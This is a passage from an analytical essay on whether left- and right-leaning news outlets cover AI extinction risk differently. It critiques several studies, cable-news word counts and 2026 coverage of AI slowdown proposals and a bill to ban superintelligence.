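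| Right-Center | *Forbes* 836, *Fortune* 593, Fox Business 248, *Observer* 62, *Reason* 58 | Almost 100% |
| Right | Hot Air 130, NewsBusters 116, *Daily Caller* 108, *RedState* 50, *Patriot Post* 26 | 93% |

The Right group consists largely of political commentary. Hot Air and RedState are conservative blogs, and NewsBusters exists to document liberal bias in the media. More than a third of the Left group's articles come from Mashable, a technology site. A site that reviews chatbots will naturally report that they are unreliable, whatever its politics, and a site full of opinion columns has more room to discuss the end of the world. The contrast in safety coverage could therefore appear even if conservatives and liberals had identical views of AI.

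NewsBusters alone could explain why the Right group reported discrimination as a harm at a higher rate than the Left group. About 167 articles in the Right group reported it. If all the other right-rated sites had done so at the Left group's rate, they would account for about 86 of these articles, leaving 81 for NewsBusters. That would be 70% of its 116 articles, which is high but not absurd for a site devoted to accusations of bias. The study doesn't give figures for each site, so this is only a possibility.

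The "Right-Center" group is an even poorer guide to conservative opinion. *Forbes* and *Fortune* supply about four-fifths of it, so its high figure for socioeconomic harm probably reflects the interests of business readers. More than half of the articles in the "Least Biased" group come from Benzinga, a financial news site. The sample is described as American, but it also includes Singapore's Channel NewsAsia and the British *Economist*.

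The comparison includes few or no articles from some of the most important conservative outlets. The five listed sites account for all but, at most, about a dozen of the "Right-Center" articles, so *The Wall Street Journal*, which has the same rating, contributed few, if any. Fox News isn't among the top five sites in the Right group, so if its website belongs to that group, it supplied no more than 26 articles. The comparison therefore provides little information about the outlets from which most American conservatives get their news.

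Paywalls are one likely reason for these gaps. Allaham and colleagues say that their sample reflects media that people can read for free, which makes sense for studying what reaches a wide public. But commentary sites are often free and quality newspapers often charge, so the sample probably overstates how much the American right's coverage resembles its blogs. The sample includes many articles from *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, but they may not be typical of what those papers publish.

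Figures for each site would help to separate the effect of politics from the effect of the type of site. If Hot Air, *RedState* and the *Daily Caller* each mentioned extinction more often than *Slate*, Vox and *The Daily Beast*, politics would be a much more convincing explanation than it is now.

### Two South Korean newspapers

A study from South Korea is closer to a like-for-like comparison. Chang (2024), in *Does the Media's Partisanship Influence News Coverage on Artificial Intelligence Issues?*, found that conservative outlets there stressed the benefits and social progress AI could bring, while progressive outlets more often stressed side effects, ethical concerns and the need for legislation.

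*Media coverage of artificial intelligence split along political lines, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by Mikyung Chang of Korea University, who compared AI coverage in the conservative newspaper *Chosun Ilbo* and the progressive *Hankyoreh*. Chang collected 684 articles published between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 30 June 2023, and kept 584 after discarding those that had little to do with AI. Two trained coders independently assigned each article to a "development" frame, which presents AI as a source of growth and better lives, or a "crisis" frame, which presents it as a source of risk.

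In Chang's comparison, the conservative *Chosun Ilbo* wrote about productivity, new business models, healthcare and education. The left-leaning *Hankyoreh* wrote about lost jobs, privacy, fake news and growing dependence on AI, and called for regulation. Both are prominent national newspapers, so the difference can't come from comparing different types of outlet. But Chang compared only one newspaper on each side, so the difference could also come from the *Chosun Ilbo*'s own habits, such as a strong business desk, rather than its conservatism.

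Both newspapers had reason to report warnings about human extinction, because the period includes the pause letter and the extinction statement. Chang's two frames don't measure how much they did, since the crisis frame would include articles about leaked personal data as well as articles about the extinction statement. The concerns that Dolan lists for the *Hankyoreh* are all closer to everyday life. The progressive newspaper may therefore have expressed more concern about AI in general without expressing more about extinction.

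Conservative outlets appear optimistic in Chang's study and alarmed in the American study by Allaham and colleagues, but the two results are compatible. Chang studied all AI news, while Allaham and colleagues first excluded articles that described no harm. A conservative outlet could publish mostly optimistic stories about AI and still mention extinction more often than progressive outlets when it writes about AI's dangers. To find out whether any outlet does this, researchers would have to count optimistic articles and extinction articles in the same sample.

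## American political television and commentary sites

No published study appears to have counted how often Fox News, CNN and MS NOW mention extinction risk. Existing television counts track names such as ChatGPT and OpenAI, so they measure AI news in general. Individual stories suggest that disagreement about the danger can be as sharp within a political side as between the two sides. Some conservative hosts want to ban superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at almost everything, while other conservatives worry more about regulation. On the left, some politicians warn of catastrophe, while critics reply that such warnings help AI companies.

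*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* found that centre-left and centre-right outlets reported similar risks, so a political difference is most likely to appear in strongly partisan outlets.

### Counting words on cable news

About six months after ChatGPT's release, CJR's *How the media is covering ChatGPT* compared how often television channels mentioned it. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, made the comparison by searching the Internet Archive's television recordings with a tool from the GDELT Project. CNBC mentioned ChatGPT most, and business channels mentioned it more than cable news channels did. Among the three big cable news channels, CNN and Fox News covered it more than MSNBC (now MS NOW).

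CNN and Fox both covered how AI would affect education and jobs. Fox also raised political bias, and one host called ChatGPT a "woke superweapon". Fox often mentioned Elon Musk, who had said that ChatGPT was in danger of becoming "woke" and later backed the letter calling for a six-month pause. Fox viewers may therefore have heard about both the letter and the complaint about woke chatbots through Musk. The ranking of channels by ChatGPT coverage does not measure how often each discussed extinction, because a channel could rank high on stories about homework alone.

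The GDELT Project's own counts have the same limitation. Its *OpenAI's ChatGPT Holding Steady On Business TV News Channels* compared mentions of OpenAI and ChatGPT on six channels. CNBC was ahead again, and one of its programmes, *Squawk on the Street*, had 11.6% of all mentions. The project's *OpenAI Has Faded From Television News* (2024) reported that the company had largely disappeared from television news by April 2024. Television may still have been interested in AI's dangers, since a guest can warn about extinction without naming OpenAI.

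GDELT Project's *A First Glimpse At A New Era In Data-Driven Journalism* describes a more powerful tool from June 2026, a search of all the text shown on screen by CNN, MS NOW and Fox News from 1 January 2025 to 10 June 2026. Software read one frame per second and counted the seconds in which a word was visible anywhere on the screen. None of GDELT's 14 searches, which included "Trump", "inflation" and "ballroom", was about AI, but the results give an idea of how hard it would be to measure coverage of extinction risk this way.

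Each channel had about 12,600 hours of airtime in that period. The word "Trump" was on screen for roughly 25% of it on MS NOW, 24% on CNN and 17% on Fox. Fox also came behind CNN on nine of the 11 topics with published totals. Fox may have covered nearly all of those topics less, or it may put less text on the screen. If it shows less text, a count of the word "superintelligence" would tend to put Fox last even if its hosts talked about the subject as much as anyone. Dividing each count by the amount of text a channel displays would help. Searching the captions of what people say would also help, because a host can discuss extinction while the on-screen banner is about something else.

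Comparisons between channels are also less reliable for rare topics. "Antifa" was on screen three times as long on Fox as on CNN, but that was still only 9.2 hours on Fox, or about one second in 1,400. If extinction risk appears even less often, one long special could determine which channel ranks first.

GDELT used Google's Gemini model to graph the results, and Gemini added unrequested explanations, including descriptions of how each channel framed the news. It had access to the daily totals, the search words and the web, but not the programmes. It attributed CNN's biggest day of Gaza coverage, 13 October 2025, to an Israeli ground offensive, but that was the day Hamas released the last living hostages under a ceasefire. GDELT warns readers about such errors, and anyone who uses the tool to study AI coverage should treat its automatic commentary on framing as guesswork.

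### CNN and Fox News on two presidents' orders

In December 2025, AllSides published a comparison of Fox's and CNN's AI coverage by Christopher Carroll, a master's student in public policy. Carroll (2025), in *Media Bias Alert*, argued that each outlet's tone depends on who holds power. He wrote that Fox attacked Joe Biden's executive order on AI and welcomed Donald Trump's, while CNN did the opposite. His evidence is five articles from the outlets' websites and includes no television coverage. The articles discuss AI policy in general, not extinction risk.

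| Outlet | President | Headline | Carroll's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | Biden | "State AGs warn Biden AI order could centralize control over tech" (shortened) | Treats regulation as a government takeover |
| Fox News | Biden | "Biden executive order for 'woke' artificial intelligence called 'social cancer'" | Sensationalism and mudslinging |
| Fox News | Trump | "Trump declares US will win global AI race during executive order signing ceremony" | Presents the order as good policy |
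| CNN | Biden | "White House tackles artificial intelligence with new executive order" | Adopts the administration's language |
| CNN | Trump | "Are AI models 'woke'? The answer isn't so simple." | Quotes only critics |

Testing Carroll's claim requires comparing each outlet's coverage under each president, but three of those four combinations have only one article. Carroll doesn't explain how he chose his five articles, and both outlets have published so much about AI that someone could probably find five to support almost any pattern.

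Carroll dates Fox's "social cancer" story to February 2023, but Biden didn't sign his main AI order until the end of October. The story was more likely about an order on racial equity from that February that included a passage on AI. That leaves one Fox article about the main order, published more than three months after the signing, whereas CNN's report covered the announcement itself. Some of the difference in tone could come from timing, because news of an announcement usually repeats what the government has just said, while reporters writing later have had time to gather objections.

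The two presidents' orders also had different aims, although Carroll thinks they were more alike than the headlines suggested. Biden's required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump's restricts which models the government can use or buy, ruling out those with "partisan bias" or "ideological agendas". An editor who opposes regulating companies and dislikes "woke" chatbots would object to the first order and approve of the second, whoever had signed them. If Trump signed a law like Biden's order, Fox's response would be a much better test of whether its coverage depends on who signs.

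Carroll concludes that both administrations feared "losing control" of AI, but he describes two different fears. Biden's was of corporations or unregulated systems running wild, and Trump's was of government or ideological elites controlling the algorithms. Only the first has much to do with catastrophic AI risk, because in the second people still control AI and the worry is that the wrong people do.

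### Stories about slowing AI down

Proposals to slow AI development produced several big stories in 2026. Comparing different outlets' reports of the same event can show whom each outlet trusts and whom it blames. The following examples illustrate such differences but can't show what any outlet usually does.

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a global mechanism that could slow or pause AI development. The conservative site BizPac Review covered the call under a plain headline, *Anthropic calls for slowdown in global AI development* (2026), and quoted the company at length. The remedy in the article is Anthropic's own proposal that several well-funded laboratories in different countries stop under the same conditions, with some way of checking that none continued in secret. BizPac Review also reported a letter to Congress from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who wanted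 safeguards on orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

Pat Gray, a host on TheBlaze, another conservative site, focused on what AI could already do. He reported that Anthropic's Claude model wrote 80% of the company's code. He also said that it could handle a four-minute task on its own in March 2024 and a 12-hour task 27 months later, with the length doubling every four months. These figures are roughly consistent, since 27 months at that rate allows nearly seven doublings and the increase requires about seven and a half. Gray presented the situation as a dilemma more than as anyone's fault. He thought that nobody wanted to slow down because so much money and progress were at stake.

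Futurism, a technology site, was more suspicious of the company, pointing out that if the whole industry stopped now, Anthropic would keep its lead. It quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who called the announcement a "bait and switch" because Anthropic had demonstrated only faster coding under human control. Scientific American noted that the plan had few specifics and was loosely modeled on treaties covering intermediate-range missiles. It quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who didn't believe the call was genuine and thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to continue at full speed.

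In these four stories, the conservative sites gave more space to Anthropic's warning, while Futurism and *Scientific American* gave more to doubts about the company's motives. The difference may have more to do with the subjects the outlets cover than with their politics, since those two cover technology and science.

The next big story came in September 2026, when two politicians on the left, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported it for the Associated Press (AP), which received the bill before other outlets. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

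The AP story takes extinction risk seriously. It quotes Sanders, who asks whether anyone wants a machine that could act independently of human control, and two AI company employees who support the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, thinks an "existential catastrophe for humanity" is the most likely outcome of the current path. Cappelletti writes that Congress had done little, that Trump had resisted calls for more oversight, and that the bill had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress.

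On 30 November, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The AP covered the decision in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) led with a different part of the essay, Anthropic's pause on general release of new advanced models.

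The headline phrase "over safety concerns" suggests that something had gone wrong, although Ortutay's own story reports Amodei's assurance that no specific incident or concern prompted the delay. The other headline's "to improve safety" makes the pause sound more routine. In Ortutay's story, Amodei proposes stricter remedies than either headline suggests. He wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and independent evaluators working inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees. He would also block the training or release of models whose abilities have outgrown their safeguards.

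Eadicicco's report also appeared on the website of a local ABC station in San Diego. News agencies and large broadcasters supply stories to many sites, which makes it hard to link coverage to an outlet's politics. A study that sorted articles by web address would credit CNN's reporting to the local station, and the same AP text could count as left-leaning on one site and right-leaning on another.

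### Two fears on the right

Some of the best-known conservative broadcasters support a ban on developing superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, released a statement calling for a ban until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist who hosts *War Room*, and Glenn Beck, the radio host who founded TheBlaze, signed the statement. Hinton, Bengio and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed.

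The statement's introduction lists worries ranging from lost jobs and freedoms to human extinction, so a signature doesn't show which of these mattered most to the signer. A populist host might fear that machines will kill everyone, or might mainly resent technology companies for putting his listeners out of work.

Only a week earlier, the Fox News website had treated talk of the apocalypse as something of a media craze. In *Apocalypse Now?*, Howard Kurtz (2025) made fun of recent articles in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. One described Bengio's fear that AI could design a pathogen to eliminate humanity. Kurtz quoted the other on the possibility that AI would destroy humanity, then added, "Have a nice day!" He also noted that some industry leaders' estimate of a 25% chance of catastrophe left a 75% chance of survival.

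But Kurtz didn't dismiss the danger. He compared AI to Frankenstein's monster and found it strange that its creators hadn't built in some safety measures. The *Times* piece included an optimist from Meta, but Kurtz reasonably expected readers to remember the scientist who couldn't sleep. The column proposes no remedy. Counting its mentions of human destruction would be misleading, since most come from liberal newspapers and Kurtz is joking about them.

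Other conservatives see regulation as the nearer threat. The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American driving-licence offices, which have a reputation for long queues. Fortune (2026) reported the accusation and noted in its headline that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Allaham and colleagues' American study classes Fortune as "Right-Center", so at least one outlet with a right-of-centre label challenged Sacks. The Fox story about state attorneys general in Carroll's comparison is closer to Sacks's view, because its headline presents central control by the government as the danger.

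These conservatives could accept a small risk of extinction and still think that a federal agency with power over all advanced computing would be worse, or would let China get ahead. The ban on superintelligence that some populists want would need somebody to inspect laboratories and punish offenders. The bill from Sanders and Casar would give that work to a new government department, which people who distrust Washington might find hard to accept.

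### Whether extinction warnings help AI companies

The left is also divided on this. Sanders and Casar treat the danger as real enough to justify a permanent ban. Other critics of the industry, such as the novelist Stephen Marche in *The Guardian*, regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Researchers CJR interviewed in 2023 had similar concerns. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society wanted journalists to spend less time on whether AI might be sentient and more on the few investors gaining wealth and power from it. Felix Simon of the Oxford Internet Institute thought sensational coverage distracted from bias, climate costs and newsrooms' growing dependence on technology companies.

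*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) collects the arguments that extinction talk serves AI companies. Such talk provides the advertising that Marche described and gives executives influence over lawmakers, who need someone to explain the danger. The resulting rules may be expensive enough to keep out smaller competitors. Companies can also appear to welcome regulation while steering it towards hypothetical future systems and away from today's products, which raise awkward questions about copyright and surveillance. The paper adds that media companies also benefit, and that well-meaning academics and campaigners can promote corporate interests by accident.

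The accusations that companies seek burdensome rules and that they avoid rules could both be true if strict requirements applied only to the most advanced models and everything else went unregulated.

Amodei has answered the charge about competition by saying, according to Fortune, that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the regulations it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or level of spending on training. This is a good answer for start-ups that build applications, but it is less convincing for those that hope to catch Anthropic, because they would lose the exemption just as they became serious rivals.

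The charge is weakest against the bill that Sanders and Casar introduced. It would permanently ban superintelligence, which several of the leading companies are trying to build, and it is hard to see how they would profit from that. Scholz and the other employees who endorsed the bill were asking Congress to restrict their own employers. The bill's requirement for federal approval of advanced systems is easier to criticise on these grounds, since the largest companies can best afford the lawyers and testing. But Sanders could accept that criticism of how the rules are written without changing his mind about the danger.

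The charge is more persuasive against what Anthropic proposed in June. BizPac Review reported that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Until they agreed, Anthropic didn't have to do anything, and it still got the headlines. In November it announced a delay without waiting for its rivals, which counts against Giansiracusa's view that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. But Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Ortutay. He also announced the delay only 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut, which followed a share sale that raised $81 billion. A sceptic might think he chose a convenient moment to reassure the public, though a company trying to please its new shareholders would not normally postpone its next product.

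## Whether left- and right-leaning outlets grew apart after 2023

No study appears to have measured the left-right gap in coverage of extinction risk both before and after 2023, so nobody knows whether it widened. The closest evidence is a master's thesis on the tone of AI news in general, which found that left- and right-leaning American outlets both became slightly more negative between 2018 and 2024, at about the same rate. Its data end before Donald Trump's second term, and Democrats and Republicans have since come to hold very different views of AI companies.

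### How to measure a change in the gap

Two groups of outlets have grown apart if the gap between them is larger after a given date than it was before. Measuring this requires the same outlets and the same coding rules in both periods. If R and L are the shares of AI articles that mention extinction in right- and left-leaning outlets, the change in the gap is:

(R after − L after) − (R before − L before)

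The shares in this table are invented.

| Case | Left, before and after | Right, before and after | Gap before | Gap after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rise equally | 1%, 4% | 2%, 5% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The right rises faster | 1%, 3% | 2%, 8% | 1 | 5 | +4 |
| The left catches up | 2%, 5% | 5%, 5% | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| The sides swap places | 1%, 6% | 3%, 4% | 2 | −2 | −4 |

The first case is the easiest to misread. Extinction's share of coverage rises by three points on both the left and the right, so the gap between them stays the same. But someone who looked only at right-leaning outlets, where the share more than doubles, or only at the later period, when the right is still ahead, might conclude that the subject had polarised the press. In the last case, the two sides change places and end up exactly as far apart as before, yet the formula gives −4, which looks like convergence.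 It therefore helps to check the size of each gap as well as the change.

Using the same outlets matters because a group's average can change even if no outlet in it changes its coverage. Suppose the right-leaning group consists of a newspaper that mentions extinction in 2% of its AI articles and a commentary site that does so in 8%. If the newspaper supplies 90 of the group's 100 articles before 2023 and 50 of 100 afterwards, the share of the group's articles that mention extinction rises from 2.6% to 5%. A new paywall at the newspaper could cause this by keeping some of its articles out of the sample.

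Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, used language models to score more than 400,000 news episodes from six American stations on a scale from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). Between 2013–2016 and 2017–2020, Fox News's average rose from 68.6 to 74.9, while MSNBC's fell from 46.1 to 34.3. The gap grew from 22.5 points to 40.6, and MSNBC accounted for almost two-thirds of the increase. These scores cover television news in general, and AI was not among the political topics analysed separately.

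A change in the gap is harder to distinguish from chance than a single gap, because it combines the sampling errors of four shares instead of two. The American study by Allaham and colleagues had about 463 right-rated and 978 left-rated articles, which would give a gap in extinction coverage a standard error of roughly 1.56 percentage points. If a study had groups of that size and similar shares in both periods, the standard error of the change would be 1.56 × √2, or about 2.2 points. The gap would have to change by about 4.3 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

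### The gap before ChatGPT

The main baseline is *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence*, in which Yi, Goenka and Pandelaere found liberal-leaning outlets more negative about AI than conservative-leaning ones. They analysed 7,840 articles that mentioned "algorithm" or "artificial intelligence". Dolan (2023), in *Liberal media outlets display a higher aversion to artificial intelligence*, reports that the articles came from American and British outlets, including *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* on the liberal side and *The Wall Street Journal* and the *Daily Mail* on the conservative side. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how analytical and authentic the writing was, as scored by word-counting software.

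A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third, traced the gap to concern about social bias. Concerns about jobs and privacy did not explain it. The analysis can't prove that concern about bias caused the negative tone, because something else, such as a newsroom's general suspicion of large companies, could have produced both.

The articles run from 25 May 2019 to 25 May 2021, a year on either side of George Floyd's death. Coverage of AI became more negative after he died, so a baseline drawn from the first year would be less negative than one drawn from the second. Dolan describes the effect as reaching outlets across the political spectrum, so it doesn't show that the gap between left- and right-leaning outlets widened in 2020.

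Yi, Goenka and Pandelaere did not measure the gap in extinction coverage, which could move in the opposite direction from the gap in tone. If conservative outlets later began to publish many frightening articles about extinction, their tone would become more negative and so closer to that of liberal outlets. The gap in tone would then shrink while the gap in extinction coverage grew.

### Seven years of American coverage

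*Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (Paluch, 2026), a master's thesis in psychology at the University of Vienna, comes closest to a proper test. It covers 14,752 articles published by 14 American outlets from January 2018 to December 2024. Paluch used AllSides labels to sort the articles into left-leaning (4,094), centrist (3,518) and right-leaning (7,140) groups. Every article contained the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", and the sample excluded opinion pieces.

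The analysis had four steps:

1. The software that Yi, Goenka and Pandelaere had used, in a newer version, scored the emotional tone of each article.
2. A second word list counted positive and negative language about the future. Subtracting one from the other gave a measure of how hopeful an article was about what was coming.
3. Paluch put both scores on a common scale on which one unit is a standard deviation, the typical spread between articles, and removed articles more than three units from the average.
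4. A statistical model fitted a straight line through the scores of each political group. It allowed each outlet its own average level, which reduces the problem of a changing mix of outlets.

Tone fell slightly, by 0.031 standard deviations a year, or about 0.22 over the seven years. It fell slightly faster in left-leaning outlets than in right-leaning ones, by about 0.008 a year. If the true trends were identical, a difference at least that large would occur 43% of the time (*p* = .43), so the thesis provides no good evidence that the two sides diverged in tone.

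The result doesn't rule out divergence either. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the *p*-value, runs from about −0.026 to 0.011 standard deviations a year. At the lower end, the tone of left-leaning outlets would have fallen 0.18 standard deviations more than that of right-leaning ones over seven years, almost as much as the whole decline in tone. It is more accurate to say that any steady divergence was small.

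These figures come from the direct comparison of the left and right slopes. The thesis also reports a single test of whether the three groups' tone trends differed, but the reported *p*-value doesn't match the test statistic. A statistic of 0.69 with two degrees of freedom implies a *p*-value of about .71, not the .950 reported. Neither value suggests that the trends differed, but the slope comparisons are more reliable.

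Language about the future became more hopeful, by 0.026 standard deviations a year, even as tone became more negative. An article can be negative about what AI is doing now and still expect great benefits from it later. Most of the rise came from centrist outlets, whose trend exceeded the left's by about 0.069 a year and the right's by about 0.063. Centrist outlets therefore moved away from both sides between 2018 and 2024, while the left and right trends barely differed from each other (*p* = .61).

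Paluch preregistered the study, recording the hypotheses and methods before running the main tests. This normally protects against choosing a hypothesis to fit the results, but the protection is weaker here because an earlier pilot study had already collected the same 14,752 American articles. The results don't look shaped to fit the hypothesis, since Paluch predicted that tone would become more positive and found the reverse. Paluch also preregistered a measure of anticipation against fear, which might have been a little closer to alarm about extinction, but left it out of the main analysis.

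### The month after ChatGPT

The thesis also compares the 30 days before ChatGPT's release with the 30 days after it, and in this comparison left- and right-leaning outlets do seem to diverge. After the release, the daily trend in tone fell by 0.034 standard deviations in right-leaning outlets and rose by 0.018 in left-leaning ones. The thesis reports that the difference, 0.052 a day, was statistically significant (*p* < .001).

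The discussion chapter contradicts this result, saying that right-leaning outlets showed no significant change after ChatGPT. Paluch may have been thinking of a different test, in which right-leaning outlets reacted to ChatGPT in much the same way as to the releases of its predecessors GPT-1 and GPT-3. After GPT-3's release in 2020, the trend turned down by almost the same amount on both sides. The upturn on the left after ChatGPT's release in 2022 was new.

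If liberal outlets were still more negative than conservative ones in November 2022, as Yi, Goenka and Pandelaere had found earlier, a rise in tone on the left and a fall on the right would have brought the two sides closer together. The thesis's figures also describe changes in the trend in tone, not in its level. An outlet whose tone was improving quickly before ChatGPT and slowly afterwards would count as having turned down, even though its articles were still becoming more positive.

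These figures may be unreliable. A difference of 0.052 standard deviations a day would add up to about 1.6 in a month, roughly seven times the total fall in tone between 2018 and 2024, so the trends can't have continued for long. The centrist trend for GPT-1 is even stranger, because it changed by 0.258 a day. That would come to nearly eight standard deviations in a month, yet Paluch had removed all data more than three standard deviations from the average. The most likely cause is a few unusual articles in a small sample.

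The reported standard errors also look too small. The change in trend after ChatGPT has a standard error of about 0.014 for all outlets together, but 0.007 for the left-leaning group and 0.006 for the right-leaning group, although smaller groups should normally have larger errors. If the errors grew in the usual way as the number of articles shrank, they would be about 0.026 for the left and 0.020 for the right, and the 95% interval for the difference between the groups would run from roughly −0.01 to 0.12. That interval includes zero, so the apparent split may be noise. This calculation is rough because it assumes that each group supplied the same proportion of articles in those two months as in the whole sample.

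### What the thesis could have missed in 2023

The study period ends on 30 December 2022, almost three months before the pause letter and five months before the extinction statement. It covers how outlets reacted to ChatGPT as a popular new product, so even a perfect measure of that reaction would be little evidence of how they cover extinction risk.

The seven-year trends do include 2023 and 2024, but a single straight line can hide a sudden change. Suppose the gap in tone between left and right had developed like this (the figures are invented):

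| Year | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in standard deviations | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The best-fitting straight line through these seven numbers is exactly flat, so a study like Paluch's would find no difference between the two sides' trends, even though the gap is five times as large in 2024 as in 2022. Fitting separate lines before and after the start of 2023 would have revealed the change. The thesis's data and scripts are public, so somebody could still do this.

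The search phrase is another weakness. The sample omits articles that complain about "ChatGPT" or "chatbots" without using the words "artificial intelligence", and such articles probably became more common after 2022. Paluch acknowledges that this could have weakened the measured trends but didn't try other search terms. If conservative and liberal writers stopped using "artificial intelligence" at different rates, the comparison between them would also be distorted.

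The thesis also left out opinion pieces, which may matter even more. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues found opinion much more slanted than news, and much of the right-leaning writing about extinction in the American study by Allaham and colleagues probably came from commentary sites such as Hot Air and *RedState*. Political differences over extinction might therefore show up first in opinion pieces.

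Above all, tone scores don't measure which subjects an outlet covers. An outlet's score might not change at all if it replaced ten angry articles about biased hiring software with ten sombre ones about human extinction.

### The case that they grew apart

Someone who thinks the gap in extinction coverage has widened since 2023 could argue as follows:

1. American news has become more partisan in general.
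2. AI has become a partisan subject.
3. Outlets tend to follow their party or their audience.
4. The resulting split extends to extinction risk.

There is good evidence that television news became more partisan. Dutta and colleagues found that partisanship increased on both the left and the right between January 2013 and March 2025. Cable stations were much further from neutral on topics such as abortion, immigration and climate change than on crime and healthcare. Coverage of extinction risk could resemble either group. The results also depend on what researchers measure. Earlier researchers judged stations by their guests' campaign donations and found that Fox, CNN and MSNBC all moved right after the 2016 election, while Dutta and colleagues scored the stations' language and found that CNN and MSNBC moved left.

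The second premise has become much more plausible since 2024. The Washington Times (2026) reported on the Axios Harris Poll, which ranks companies' reputations among Americans. In 2024, Democrats and Republicans viewed AI companies roughly the same way. By 2026, Republicans' views had become more positive, while Democrats' favourable views had almost disappeared. The newspaper linked the shift to the Trump administration's support for AI and deregulation.

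However, a poll about companies doesn't show that news coverage has split. Drawing on earlier political research, Allaham and colleagues list three conditions for an issue to become politicised: people take opposing positions on it, the media cover it heavily, and the public thinks it matters. AI as a whole now meets at least the first two, but it is less clear whether extinction risk does, because it remains a small part of AI news.

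On the third premise, Dutta and colleagues found that CNN and MSNBC did respond to who held power, moving left during Republican presidencies and moderating under Democratic ones. Fox moved further right after every election, whoever won, which fits following its audience better than reacting to the president. Carroll argued, from only five articles, that the tone of Fox and CNN on AI policy depends on the president's party. Yi told Virginia Tech that media sentiment is "a powerful driver of public opinion", so partisan coverage may also have helped to create the partisan audience.

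A change of president can distort measurements of the gap between left- and right-leaning outlets. Comparing 2022 with 2025 would also compare Joe Biden's presidency with Donald Trump's, and if AI coverage follows the general pattern, CNN and MSNBC would have moved left between those years even if nothing about AI had changed. Comparing years under the same president would avoid this problem, such as 2022 and 2024 under Biden or 2019 and 2025 under Trump, although hardly anyone was writing about extinction from AI in 2019.

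The fourth premise is the weakest, because it isn't clear how a partisan split would affect extinction coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* found extinction in 9.1% of right-rated and 6.8% of left-rated articles about AI's harms, pooled over 2022 to 2024. If right-leaning outlets came to share Republican readers' warmer view of AI companies, they would presumably write less about extinction, and left-leaning outlets might write more. The gap would then close and reverse. Left-leaning outlets might instead express hostility to the companies by accusing them of inventing the danger. So even if AI is now thoroughly partisan, the gap in extinction coverage could have widened, narrowed or reversed.

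### The case that they did not

The strongest evidence against divergence is that tone declined at a similar rate on both sides. Paluch suggests that AI's growing importance to policy and its widely discussed risks may have affected journalists' language whatever their outlet's politics. The same could be true of extinction coverage. Every newsroom received the extinction statement on the same day, and many outlets run the same news agency copy. Shared events would tend to produce the first case in the invented table, where both sides write more about extinction and the gap doesn't change. No one has checked this for extinction coverage, but the explanation is simple and doesn't require outlets to have coordinated or changed their politics.

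Readers' impressions are also evidence against divergence, at least for a time. Ipsos' *People are split on whether news coverage of AI is favorable*, an undated note on a survey of Americans, found no partisan split in how favourable people thought AI coverage was. Democrats and Republicans had disagreed widely when Ipsos asked the same question about coverage of the economy earlier that year. Ipsos concluded that AI "doesn't seem to have become partisan just yet".

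The survey is indirect evidence. Its question covered films as well as news, and two people can find coverage equally unfavourable after reading different stories, such as one about woke chatbots and another about job losses. Without a date for the survey, its result is also hard to reconcile with the Axios Harris Poll. The survey may have taken place before opinions of AI companies split, or people may disagree about the companies without noticing any difference in the news.

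In British studies, Brennen and colleagues found clear political differences in 2018, and Roe and Perkins found few in 2023. These findings suggest convergence only weakly, because the studies are not directly comparable. They covered different outlets, and the headlines that Roe and Perkins coded have much less room for a political angle than whole articles.

Liberal outlets were more negative across all AI news in 2019–2021, and right-rated outlets mentioned extinction in a slightly larger share of articles about harm in 2022–2024. Concluding from this that alarm about AI moved from left to right after ChatGPT would repeat the same mistake, because the two results cover different outlets and measure different things. The South Korean study that Dolan described covers only seven months, so it can show a gap between the sides but not whether that gap changed.

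Extinction risk also arguably never became a clearly partisan issue. Allaham and colleagues did not find politicised language in the domain that includes rogue AI, and both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed the 2025 call to ban superintelligence. If the warning isn't associated with either party, partisan outlets have less reason to take opposite positions on it. But this could change quickly if one party adopted a ban as its policy and the other opposed it.

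The two cases mostly concern different years. The thesis covers the period up to December 2024 and the study by Allaham and colleagues up to October 2024, while much of the evidence that AI has become partisan comes from 2025 and 2026. Left- and right-leaning outlets could have started to grow apart after 2024 without either study detecting it.

### Data that could settle it

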